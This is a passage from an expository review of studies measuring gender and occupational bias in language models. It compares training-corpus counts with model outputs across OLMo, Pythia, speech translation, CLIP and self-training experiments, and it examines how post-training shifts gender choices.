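This combination does occur in other models. For *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to write the opening of a story about a character with a given occupation, 75 times for each of 106 occupations, and inferred the character's gender from the name. Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of a model's characters, yet the order of the occupations, from most male to most female, still resembled people's stereotypes. For one version of Llama 3.2 3B, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.70, so about 85% of all pairs of occupations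 were in the same order as in people's stereotypes, ignoring ties. Counting men and women is therefore not enough to tell whether a model's stereotypes have changed. Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the female majority, so their results don't show how Derner and colleagues' stories affected stereotypes.

Testing for stereotypes about jobs is also harder in Spanish, because the ending of a job title often shows the worker's gender. A common test for BERT-style models measures how strongly a job word is linked to a male or female subject. Biesialska, Solans and colleagues, in *On the Relationship of Social Gender Equality and Grammatical Gender* (2024), found that this test gave overlapping scores for mostly male, mostly female and balanced jobs in Spanish. They replaced the jobs with economic sectors, as in "my sister works in the fishing sector", because the name of a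 sector doesn't change with the worker's gender. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), a pair of bias benchmarks for Spanish and Catalan, supplies each noun with its correct article to keep the test sentences grammatical.

### Swapping when other words have to agree

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) requires changing the gender of existing sentences. Derner and colleagues did not have to do this because GPT-4o wrote new stories. In Spanish, the change can affect several words. If the engineer is a woman, "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" ("The German engineer is very skilled") becomes "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta", with a different article, noun and both adjectives. Many participles change too, as in "fue elegido" and "fue elegida" ("was elected").

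Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, developed a method with four steps:

1. Analyse the sentence to find each word's dictionary form, part of speech and grammatical gender, and which words depend on which.
2. Change the gender of a noun that refers to a person.
3. Work out which other words have to change.
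4. Produce the new forms, such as "experta" from "experto".

The third step uses a probability model called a Markov random field. It gives each possible set of grammatical labels a probability proportional to a product over all pairs of linked words i and j:

φ(mᵢ) × ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ)

Here, mᵢ is the label of word i, such as "feminine singular". The factor ψ, which the model learns from grammatically labelled sentences, is high when the two labels fit together. The factor φ is greater than 1 if a word keeps its original label, and 1 if it doesn't, which discourages needless changes. Once "ingeniero" has become "ingeniera", changing "experto" to "experta" lowers φ to 1 but makes ψ much higher, so the model changes the adjective.

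On hand-annotated sentences, the method produced the correct form for about 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, not counting the nouns that the researchers had changed themselves. Most words don't need to change, though, and in Spanish the method caught only about 74% of those that did. In a phrase such as "un ingeniero y escritor" ("an engineer and writer"), it may change "ingeniero" but not "escritor", because it cannot detect that both words refer to the same person. It also has difficulty with "alemán", which can mean a German man or the German language.

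Zmigrod and colleagues then trained small language models on a million Wikipedia sentences in each of four languages. They compared the original text with simple swapping and with their own method. To measure stereotyping, they subtracted the log-probability of a feminine phrase, such as "la ingeniera buena" ("the good female engineer"), from that of the masculine version. The table shows their results for "engineer", with the masculine lead averaged over four adjectives, and a comparison between a correct phrase and an ungrammatical one:

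| Training text | Masculine lead over feminine | Lead of "el ingeniero bueno" over "el ingeniera bueno" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| With simple swapping | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| With agreement | 0.9 | 5.0 |

For this noun, simple swapping reduced the model's preference for the masculine form almost as much, but it also made the model prefer an ungrammatical phrase to a correct one. Across all the nouns, the method that preserves grammatical agreement reduced the stereotyping score by an average factor of 2.5, with the factor ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish.

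This score does not separate the two kinds of bias either, because a general lean towards masculine phrases would also raise it. In Spanish, however, Zmigrod and colleagues looked separately at nouns that were at least 75% masculine in the text and nouns that were at least 75% feminine, and found less stereotyping in both groups. A general shift towards feminine forms alone would have increased stereotyping for the mostly feminine nouns, so at least some of the associations themselves must have weakened.

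## From the Dolma corpus to the gender choices of OLMo models

The companies behind Llama and Qwen do not publish the models' training text, so the Spanish experiment could not compare it with the stories the models wrote. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models along with their training data. Researchers can therefore count how often a job occurs near male and female words in the corpus, then see which gender the model gives to people with that job. Unlike the pronoun-swap experiment with OLMo 2, the two main studies of this kind did not change the data, so they can show whether the text and the output agree, but not why.

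### Women and men near 220 occupations

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, studied OLMo 7B, an early model in the family, and Dolma, its corpus of about three trillion tokens. They published a conference version in 2026. For the corpus, they followed three steps:

1. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved 100,000 Dolma documents that mention it.
2. They split the documents into sentences and looked for gendered words, such as "he" or "sister", in the same sentence as the occupation.
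3. They calculated the female share of these gendered words for each occupation.

Only 28 of the 220 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the largest female share, at 84.8%. Overall, women's share of the mentions was lower than their share of the jobs in US labour statistics.

Thaler and colleagues also scored each group of jobs by its distance from parity. With two genders, this score is the difference between women's share and 50%, in either direction. Construction jobs scored 0.37, so women's share was about 13%, while healthcare support jobs scored 0.01. The average for all occupations was 0.25. Since only 28 jobs leaned female, and none by more than 35 points, women's average share must have been between about 25% and 34%. That is two to three male words for each female one, similar to the other corpora with a clear male majority.

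A sector that scores at parity can still have a gender association. Healthcare support, for example, may score near zero because its association with women cancels out the general surplus of men. Thaler and colleagues similarly attribute the low scores of mostly female sectors to women's overall underrepresentation.

The counts are also rough. "The plumber told her that the boiler was broken" adds a female mention to "plumber", although the woman is the customer. Some search terms, such as "model", "driver" and "estimator", have other common meanings. These mistakes probably make jobs look more alike than they are, because the stray gendered words would tend to reflect the corpus's overall mix of male and female words.

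### How closely the base model follows the corpus

To test the models, Thaler and colleagues wrote 23 prompts. Thirteen were neutral, five praised the worker and five criticised them. The base model, which had only been through pretraining, received unfinished sentences such as "On a typical day, the plumber". The researchers generated 50 responses to each prompt for each job, with four settings for how the model selects words, and did the same for two later versions of the model. This gave them more than three million texts in total. They kept only those in which all the gendered words had the same gender.

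In the base model's texts, women's share of each job correlated strongly with their share of that job in Dolma. Prompt wording and decoding settings together explained only about 2% of the variation.

The correlation would be just as strong if the model halved every job's share of women, so it cannot show a general shift. For that, Thaler and colleagues measured *amplification*, the average change from corpus to output:

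amplification = average over jobs of (women's share in the output − women's share in Dolma)

For the base model, this came to −8.5 percentage points, so women were even rarer in its output than in the corpus. The sign shows whether women's share rose or fell, not whether a stereotype grew. Women's share fell by 15.7 points for farming, fishing and forestry jobs and rose by 2.7 points for cleaning jobs. Both changes strengthened a stereotype, but they partly cancel out in the average.

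Discarding texts that mention both genders may have produced some of the apparent amplification. Suppose that 25% of gendered words are female and that every text contains two gendered words, chosen independently. Then of every 16 texts, 9 have only male words, 1 has only female words and 6 have both. Discarding the mixed texts leaves women with 10% of the remaining texts, 15 points below their share of the words. The effect should be smaller in real texts, which often follow one person throughout. But Thaler and colleagues describe discarding mixed texts only for the model's output, and if they did not do the same to the corpus, this could account for part of the 8.5-point difference.

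### What instruction tuning changed in OLMo 7B

The two later versions had undergone post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. OLMo 7B SFT had undergone supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers. OLMo 7B Instruct had also undergone direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

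Post-training reversed the direction of the change. Women's share was now higher than in Dolma, by an average of 10.5 points in the SFT version and 27.1 points in the Instruct version. (The simple averages of the paper's 22 sectors are somewhat different, at −7, +13 and +33 points for the three versions, but they show the same pattern.)

The table shows selected sectors. The shares in Dolma come from the distance scores, and the last column shows how much the odds of the model choosing a woman rose between the base and Instruct versions. The shares and the increases are approximate.

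| Sector | Women's share in Dolma | Base, change from Dolma | SFT, change from Dolma | Instruct, change from Dolma | Odds of a woman, base to Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 13% | −7 | +5 | +10 | × 5 |
| Installation and repair | 23% | −14 | −3 | +7 | × 4 |
| Architecture and engineering | 19% | −7 | +21 | +51 | × 17 |
| Life and social science | 26% | −5 | +32 | +52 | × 13 |
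| Healthcare practitioners | 41% | −13 | +19 | +37 | × 9 |
| Cleaning | 52% | +3 | +11 | +29 | × 4 |

The odds rose at least fourfold in each of these sectors, which looks like a general lean towards women, but they rose much more in engineering and science than in manual work. In Dolma, women were slightly rarer near engineering jobs than near repair jobs, but in the Instruct model's output they made up about 70% of engineers and 30% of repair workers.

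Post-training therefore changed some gender associations as well as the overall balance. The familiar gap between engineering and cleaning narrowed, while the gap between engineering and repair grew. Thaler and colleagues conclude that the stereotype of manual labour as men's work persists. The correlation with Dolma also fell to moderate or low, as expected if women's share rose much more in some jobs than in others.

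Different prompts could explain part of the jump between the base and SFT versions. The base model continued unfinished sentences, while the later versions followed instructions, such as describing a specific person with the job. Such an instruction may lead a model to invent a named individual, whatever its training. The SFT and Instruct versions received the same prompts, so the 17-point rise between them is better evidence that post-training increased women's share.

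### Four stages of OLMo 3

Chen and colleagues suspected that post-training caused the female majority in their ten models' stories. To test this, they compared two of OpenAI's newer models with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model without post-training. GPT-2 XL's stories had a male protagonist 82% of the time. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in size and pretraining text.

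In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) made a closer comparison by testing four checkpoints of the same model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. These were the base model and the versions after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model for solving tasks whose answers a program can check.

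Each prompt described a fictional worker by occupation and by whether they had been to university. The 15 occupations ranged from carpenter to secretary. In half of the experiment the prompt also stated the worker's gender, and in the other half the model had to choose it. The experiment used four checkpoints and four temperatures (which set how random the output is) and produced 19,200 narratives, 9,600 in each half.

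A second language model read each narrative and labelled the person as male, female or neither. When the prompt had stated the gender, the label matched it 90.5% of the time. Counting pronouns would have missed the 15.9% of those narratives that were in the first person and contained no gendered pronouns.

For the narratives without a stated gender, Gadhia and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each stage changed the odds of a woman. The last two columns show what the results would mean for two example jobs:

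| Checkpoint | Odds of a woman, relative to base | 95% confidence interval | Job at 50% women in base | Job at 5% women in base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 | 70% | 11% |
| DPO | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 | 73% | 13% |
| RLVR | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 | 76% | 14% |

All three stages clearly differ from the base model, but their intervals overlap too much to show that DPO and RLVR each added to the rise. Most of the rise came at the SFT stage, where the prompt also changed. The base model continued a narrative beginning "The carpenter is", while the later checkpoints received an instruction to write one.

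Occupation affected the models' choice of gender far more than the training stage did. The odds that a model chose a woman were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 7.40 times as high for a nurse. They were 0.23 times as high for an engineer, 0.016 for a mechanic and 0.006 for a carpenter. A university education also doubled the odds of a woman, which fits the split between professional and manual work in OLMo 7B.

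These odds ratios cannot show whether post-training changed the differences between jobs. The regression gives each training stage a single multiplier for all 15 occupations, so it assumes that the gaps stay the same. The evidence that stereotypes persisted comes from the separate results for each occupation, in which jobs done mostly by men remained the least likely to go to a woman. That ranking could persist even if the gaps shrank or grew considerably, as some did in OLMo 7B. Estimating a separate multiplier for each job would show whether the gaps also changed in OLMo 3.

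For nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered, the OLMo 3 base model already chose women more often than their share of the US workforce would predict. In the OLMo 7B base model's output, by contrast, women appeared even less often than in its corpus. The OLMo 3 prompt may explain some of this difference, because it includes an instruction to supply missing details, such as gender. The models also learned from different corpora. If the newer corpus contains more text written by other chatbots, OLMo 3 could have picked up some of those chatbots' preference for female characters during pretraining.

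### Descriptions when the prompt states the gender

Gadhia and colleagues also measured how much the models' narratives about the same kind of worker differed from one another in content. In the base model, narratives about women were slightly more varied than those about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Post-training made the narratives about men much more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For women, the increase was only 0.27 after SFT, and there was no significant increase after DPO or RLVR.

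By the last stage, the difference had reversed, and narratives about men were more varied by about half a standard deviation. The final model tends to repeat itself more when it has to write about a woman, even though it chooses women more often when it has a choice.

Other changes favoured women. Post-training made the narratives less positive in tone, perhaps because they mentioned more of the challenges the prompt asked for, but the drop was smaller for women. Regard for women, a measure of how favourably a text presents their social standing, also fell less after DPO. But a person's job affected regard far more than gender did. Teachers had the highest regard and mechanics the lowest. They differed by 2.15 standard deviations, about ten times the gender difference in the base model.

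Most of these gender differences did not appear when the model chose the person's gender itself. Stating the gender may lead the model to write about what it associates with men or women, while a gender that emerges halfway through a story influences its content less.

### Can the fine-tuning data explain the shift?

OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning data are public, so Gadhia and colleagues could check whether women appear in the data more often than men. The dataset's roughly 2.1 million instruction-answer pairs contain 2,412,130 female words and 2,239,724 male ones, or 7.7% more female words. The researchers also used a classifier to label the gender of people mentioned with each of 15 occupations. Most of the occupations appeared mainly with men, although secretarial and caring jobs appeared mainly with women.

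Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither count explains the shift after SFT. A 7.7% surplus corresponds to odds of 1.08 to 1, while the odds of a woman in the narratives rose by a factor of 2.31. Occupation mentions lean towards men, so learning from them should have had the opposite effect.

The argument about the size of the surplus leaves out what the model predicted beforehand. Nearly balanced text can cause a large shift in a model that started far from balance. Suppose a model learned from text with two male words for each female one, so its odds of a female word are 0.5. If further training makes it match text with odds of 1.08, its odds rise by a factor of 2.15, close to the observed 2.31. In the Spanish experiment, balanced stories likewise reduced a male majority. The explanation fits OLMo 3 less well, because its base model already chose women more often than their share of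 the workforce in most jobs.

The second count has a different problem, because the classifier read only the user's side of each example and not the answer. Fine-tuning of this kind normally trains a model to produce the answers, so the occupation labels describe text that the model mostly did not learn to write. For example, an instruction might ask for a story about an engineer without mentioning gender, and the answer might make the engineer a woman.

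Total word counts can miss such answers too, because they combine stories with every other kind of text in the dataset. The list of gendered words also leaves out first names, so a first-person story narrated by an engineer called Elena might add no female words. Labelling only the answers that invent a person, using both names and pronouns, would be a much better test of whether the SFT data explain the shift.

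SFT data cannot explain changes that occur later, during DPO or RLVR. In DPO, the difference between the preferred and rejected answers matters more than the total number of men and women. If 60% of the characters in preferred answers were men, compared with 70% in rejected answers, DPO could make the model write about women more often even though the data contained more men. This could happen unintentionally if the model that wrote more of the preferred answers also wrote more about women.

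Post-training also makes models more repetitive, which could turn a modest preference for women into a strong one. When Vo and colleagues gave OLMo 3 arbitrary choices, the share of prompts with one dominant answer rose from 17.8% in the base model to 35.8% after SFT, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after RLVR. If post-training squared the odds of each choice, a job with 60% women would rise to 69%, while one with 10% would fall to 1%.

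This could raise the overall odds that a narrative is about a woman. Gadhia and colleagues deliberately included some jobs that men mostly do but that the base model assigned mostly to women, and repetition would increase women's share in those jobs. Jobs such as carpenter would have little influence on the regression, because nearly all their narratives are about men at every stage. Consistent with this, the model chose women more often at low temperatures, which make its most probable choices more frequent.

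However, repetition alone would make the most male jobs even more male, so it cannot explain a rise in women's share of every kind of job. In OLMo 7B, women's share rose even in construction and repair. A general shift towards women and a stronger tendency to pick the gender already chosen more often for each job may both have contributed.

Even with public data, the source of a preference can be hard to find. Vo and colleagues searched the SFT data for examples that could explain 1,590 of the model's dominant answers, but found a clear match for only a small fraction. A preference for female characters may come from thousands of examples that each have a small effect, or from an association learned in pretraining that SFT made easier to express.

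### Talking animals

The lean towards women does not extend to talking animals. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six leading models the start of a story in which a talking animal says that it must go somewhere, and asked for up to three more sentences. They used seven animals and four settings, such as a river or a kitchen, and collected 23,800 stories. The main character had masculine pronouns in 40.6% of them and feminine pronouns in 2.2%. In the rest, the models used neutral pronouns, almost always "it", or repeated the animal's name.

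An earlier survey gave nearly the same task to 1,327 people. The table includes their answers and adds the female share of the characters that had a gender:

| Writer | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral or no pronoun | Female share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 25% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% | 10% |
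| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7% | 1.7% | 35.6% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% | 3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 27.9% | 0.2% | 71.9% | 1% |

The models wrote fewer female characters than people did, but for different reasons. When OLMo 3 gave an animal a gender, it chose female almost as often as people did, so its total was low mainly because it avoided giving animals a gender. GPT-5.1 used gendered pronouns more often than people did, but almost always masculine ones. The comparison is slightly uneven because people completed only the story set at the river. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female, still only about a fifth of the human figure.

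OLMo 3 is especially useful here because Gadhia and colleagues also studied it. In their narratives, post-training increased the odds that a character was a woman, but in the animal stories the finished model used masculine pronouns 3.6 times as often as feminine ones. A general preference for female words cannot explain both results. The tasks also differ, since the job prompt calls for details such as gender, while a three-sentence animal story can easily omit them.

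Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers use neutral language to avoid gender bias and have paid less attention to stories about animals than to stories about people at work. They did not examine any training data or compare models before and after post-training. Walsh explains in UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) that researchers can only test these largely proprietary models from the outside. OLMo 3 is an exception, and giving the animal prompt to its four checkpoints would show whether the neutral pronouns first appeared after post-training.

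The male majority among gendered animals could come from ordinary books. UW News reports that Walsh had previously studied 300 popular children's books and found that a majority of the 13 most common animals were usually male, with frogs and wolves male more than 90% of the time. A model could learn that pattern in pretraining and keep it if its later training contained few animal stories, even as that training changed how it wrote about engineers and scientists.

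## Gender preferences that corpus counts do not explain

OLMo 3's shift towards women after fine-tuning did not match simple counts of men and women in its fine-tuning data. Several other experiments have found a similar mismatch between a model's preferences and its training text. A mismatch doesn't prove that the preference came from outside the text. The researchers may have counted the wrong thing, or the model may have had other information, such as the sound of a speaker's voice.

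### Sentences made of neutral words

Belem and colleagues tested whether models still prefer one pronoun when nothing else in a sentence has a strong link to gender. They first counted how often each word in the Pile shared a ten-word window with "she" and with "he". From these counts, they scored the word by the PMI difference described in the first section. They then built pairs of sentences in four steps:

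1. They picked 500 words with scores between −0.263 and 0.263. If the scores use natural logarithms, such a word is at most 1.3 times as likely near one pronoun as near the other. "Dormitory" and "baths" lean slightly female, "decision" and "motivational" slightly male.
2. They asked ChatGPT for short sentences that contain each word and "he", and then for others with "she".
3. They swapped the pronoun to make the second sentence of each pair. If ChatGPT judged either version unlikely, they discarded the pair. This removed a sentence about someone called Brad, for example.
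4. They dropped every pair that contained a word with a score beyond a set limit, such as 0.65 in either direction.

This left roughly 3,700 pairs in the set with the shortest sentences, which ChatGPT had to keep to about five words. Six computer scientists read 100 examples from each set and on average considered 97% of them neutral.

Across the 28 models, the share of short sentence pairs that counted as neutral ranged from 9% for MPT 30B to 41% for GPT-J-6B. A pair counted as neutral if the model's probabilities for the two sentences were within a factor of 1.65 of each other. Larger models were not consistently more or less neutral. Most models preferred "she" as the person who "hung up the telephone", and 22 of the 28 preferred "he" in "We appreciate that he's here".

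Compared with no limit, a limit of 0.65 on word scores changed the neutral share of the short pairs by at most 1.3 percentage points. If word associations caused most of the preferences, the limit should have made a larger difference. This test is imperfect, because the limit applies to each word separately and weak associations can add up. Two words with scores of 0.6 would together make "she" about 3.3 times as likely, if their effects were independent.

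### Could "he" simply be more common?

The low scores alone are not evidence that the models' preferences depart from the corpus counts. Belem and colleagues expected a model that had learned the Pile faithfully to have no preference in these sentences, but as the first section explained, a surplus of "he" in the training text is enough to make a model fail this test.

The direction of the preferences is better evidence. If pronoun frequency explained them, models trained on the same text should all lean the same way. The Pythia models all trained on the Pile in the same order, and a second set trained on a version without duplicate documents. In the table, the lean is the percentage of pairs in which a model clearly preferred "she" minus the percentage in which it clearly preferred "he". All the figures use the 0.65 limit.

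| Pythia model | Neutral short pairs | Lean, short pairs | Lean, short pairs, no duplicates in training | Lean, WinoBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 21% | −38 | +8 | −94 |
| 160M | 16% | −64 | −70 | −85 |
| 410M | 29% | −37 | −75 | −48 |
| 1.4B | 18% | −61 | +56 | −62 |
| 2.8B | 19% | +52 | +43 | −56 |
| 6.9B | 12% | +62 | −10 | −55 |
| 12B | 32% | +19 | +48 | −60 |

Seven of the 14 models lean towards "he" in the short sentences and seven towards "she". Removing duplicates may have changed the pronoun ratio a little, but that can't explain why the 1.4B model moved strongly towards "she" and the 6.9B model moved strongly towards "he". The Pile's overall ratio does not determine which pronoun a Pythia model prefers in these sentences.

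Some of the preferences are also too strong for a three-to-one imbalance in pronoun frequency to explain. For Pythia 6.9B, roughly 90% of the short pairs count as neutral only if the tolerance is raised from 1.65 to about 1,000.

Belem and colleagues applied the same limit to WinoBias, which left 409 of its 1,586 sentences. On these, by contrast, all 28 models leaned towards "he". That is what pronoun frequency would predict if "he" is more common in the models' training text, as it is in most corpora.

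The position of the pronoun may explain why the two tests disagree. At least half of the short sentences begin with the pronoun, whereas in WinoBias it typically follows about nine other words. For a sentence that begins with the pronoun, the preference splits into two parts:

log [P(She hung up) / P(He hung up)] = log [P(She) / P(He)] + log [P(hung up | She) / P(hung up | He)]

The first term on the right is the model's preference for "She" or "He" as the first word, with no earlier context. It is the same for every sentence that opens with a pronoun, so it would push all of them toward the same gender, however neutral the other words are. Few documents begin with either word, so a model probably learns this preference from little evidence, and the preference could easily differ between models trained on the same text.

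Results from longer sentences only partly support this explanation. When ChatGPT could use up to 20 words per sentence, OPT 6.7B's lean shrank from −49 to −5, but OLMo 7B's barely changed, from +46 to +44. Belem and colleagues found no obvious patterns in the sentences themselves. Calculating the two terms separately, or putting the same neutral sentence in front of every test sentence, would show how much the opening word matters.

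The Pythia models' opposite leans are therefore a real departure from the counts, but the departure may be narrow, mainly affecting how a text begins.

### Translating a speaker's words

*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* compares how often the masculine and feminine forms of a term appear in training data with which form speech translation models prefer. The English sentence "I have become a student" is translated into Italian with "diventato" if the speaker is a man and "diventata" if the speaker is a woman. The researchers studied such terms in translations into Spanish, French and Italian. The models had trained on a single public collection, so the researchers could count both forms of each term in it.

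The masculine form made up 68% to 71% of a term's occurrences on average, depending on the language. Yet when the main model chose a feminine form, that form was the rarer of the two in 86% to 92% of cases. The researchers conclude that the model learned a general masculine skew instead of each term's usual gender.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model had the speaker's audio. It chose the right form for 77% to 81% of the feminine terms and 91% to 94% of the masculine ones. The masculine form is more common for most terms, so a model that correctly recognises a woman's voice has to choose the rarer form most of the time.

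The same data allow a fairer comparison. Across the three languages, the model translated 1,043 terms whose masculine form was more common in training and 109 whose feminine form was. It chose the feminine for 42% of the mostly masculine terms and 53% of the mostly feminine ones. Which form was more common therefore seems to have had a small effect at most. Even this difference might arise because women more often use the terms whose feminine form is common.

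The researchers replaced the audio information with zeros to test which gender form the model would predict without the voice. The model then gave the masculine form an average probability of 74% to 81%, more than its share of the training data. For example, "diventato" had a 57% share in the data, but the model gave it a probability of 85% without the audio. With the audio of one woman's sentence, the model gave "diventata" a probability of 99%.

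The rise from about 70% to as much as 81% could mean that the model exaggerated either the overall skew or the skew of each term. Exaggerating each term's skew would produce a similar rise because the masculine form is more common for nine terms in ten. For example, squaring the odds of a term that is 70% masculine makes it about 84% masculine. Comparing the two shares term by term would help separate these explanations.

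A second type of model, trained on data from the same collection, gave the masculine form only 63% to 64% when the audio was replaced with zeros, slightly less than that form's share of the data. Models can therefore either amplify or reduce the same surplus of masculine forms. Neither model was trained on inputs of zeros, so these percentages may not reflect exactly what each one learned from text.

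Hiding the parts of the audio that most influenced the main model's choice of gender gives better evidence of a masculine default. This changed the gender of 52% to 67% of its feminine translations, but only 19% to 25% of its masculine ones. The model apparently chooses the feminine only when something in the audio supports it, and otherwise defaults to the masculine. The researchers warn that rebalancing the training text may not be enough to prevent misgendering. Their results show that a voice can outweigh the training text, but not that the masculine default would survive training on balanced text.

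### The same text with a different training task

The two speech models differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why one leaned more masculine. *Seq vs Seq* offers a much cleaner comparison. Its Ettin models come in pairs, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, and the models in each pair share the same size and training text, up to 2 trillion tokens. One is an encoder, like BERT, which can use the words on both sides of a gap, and the other is a decoder, which writes text and can use only the words that came before.

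The encoders chose neutral pronouns much more often than the decoders. Half of the test sentences had a male stereotype and half a female one. Both models in each pair were trained on text with the same number of each pronoun near each job, so the counts cannot account for the difference.

The researchers scored encoders by having them fill a gap in the sentence, and decoders by comparing whole sentences with different pronouns. The two methods are comparable in principle, because both use the words on each side of the pronoun, so the decoders are not at an obvious disadvantage.

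It is less clear whether the training task changed the models' gender associations or only their general preference for certain pronouns. On a harder version of the test, the models had to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and many did little better than guessing. The largest encoder was right 68% of the time and the largest decoder 57%, where chance is 50%. If a model has trouble connecting a pronoun with the right person, that person's job may also have little effect on which pronoun it chooses. Separate totals for jobs with male and female stereotypes would help show whether the associations changed, but the results include only the total share of each kind of pronoun.

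### Training on a model's own biographies

A model's output can become training text, and the corpus counts may then change from one round of training to the next. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, balanced across 28 professions but not between men and women. They then trained it for five more rounds, each on a new set of biographies that the model had written.

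The model wrote these biographies in one of two ways. In the seeded version, it continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so it produced about half of the text. In the few-shot version, it read three real biographies and wrote a new one.

After each round, the researchers gave the model real biographies and asked it to choose the person's profession from two similar ones, such as nurse and physician. The gap for a profession is the accuracy for men minus the accuracy for women, in percentage points. A negative gap for nurses means that the model chooses correctly less often for male nurses than for female nurses.

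| Profession | After human text | After five seeded rounds | After five few-shot rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | −9 | −43 | −29 |
| Attorney | +21 | +49 | 0 |
| Personal trainer | +5 | +16 | +32 |
| Pastor | +44 | +42 | +36 |
| Interior designer | −30 | −21 | −7 |
| Paralegal | −21 | −27 | +8 |
| Software engineer | −5 | +6 | −2 |
| Overall size of the gaps, all 28 | 13.2 | 19.4 | 13.5 |

The overall gap is the root mean square of the gaps for each profession, which ignores their sign and gives large gaps more weight. In the seeded version, the gap grew in 20 professions, shrank in seven and stayed at zero for photographers. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that repeated training strengthens existing associations before the model gets noticeably worse at other things. The first seeded round supports this, since the overall gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 while the model's score on MMLU,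 a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed at about 42%. That rise was no larger than the earlier one from training on human biographies, which raised the gap from 10.3 to 13.2.

Growing gaps can still result from the corpus counts. If a model wrote in exactly the proportions it had learned, training on its own text would leave those proportions unchanged on average. But the researchers used a temperature of 0.9, which makes likely words slightly likelier by raising their odds to the power 1/0.9. Suppose a model has learned odds of 3 to 1 that a nurse is a woman, and in each round it learns the exact proportions in its latest training text. The odds rise to 3.4 to 1 after one round and 6.4 to 1 after five, increasing the share of nurses who are women from 75% to 87%.

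At every step, this hypothetical model would match the text it had just been trained on. The real models should change more slowly in the seeded version, where half of each biography is human-written and often reveals the person's gender. Counting the men and women in each profession in every new set of biographies would show how much of the growth the text can explain.

Temperature cannot explain why other gaps shrank or changed sign. In the few-shot version, a likely cause is that the model became worse at the test itself. Its MMLU score fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing, and its accuracy on the professions fell from 80% to 72%. A model that gives the same answer to every question about attorneys and paralegals shows no gender gap. The gap for attorneys rose to 44 points after two rounds and then disappeared, so its disappearance is poor evidence that the association had weakened.

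Some of the changes are probably noise. In the seeded version, the gap for fashion models went from −21 points after four rounds to +24 after five. The test also has few people of one gender in some professions. For example, only about 7% of its dietitians are men. Other measures of bias did not show a consistent trend either. After five seeded rounds, the score on SoFA, which compares the probabilities of stereotypes about different groups, had doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. But in the gender items of CrowS-Pairs, the share of stereotyped sentences that the model preferred had fallen from 57.8% to 55.6%.

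### Balancing images and captions

Unlike these experiments, *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) evened out the numbers of men and women in the training data. It studied CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. The researchers dropped about 10% of the examples to balance the data and remove the link between gender and occupation, and they switched between the original and balanced data partway through training. The model's general tendency to prefer "man" to "woman" as a label depended mostly on the data it saw last, even if that was only the final 10%. Its associations between gender and occupations changed more gradually, depending on how long it had trained on balanced data but not on whether that came early or late. Much of the association also remained after balancing. In a newer model of the same kind, the largest gender gap for any occupation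 fell only from 39 to 30 points on one set of face photographs. One possible reason is that images contain other cues. A cockpit looks like machinery, and a model may link machinery with men because of other pictures. The researchers also tried to remove the links between gender and such cues, including computers and briefcases. In CLIP, this helped reduce the general preference for "man" but made the associations with occupations harder to reduce, probably because so many conditions could not all be met with the same data.
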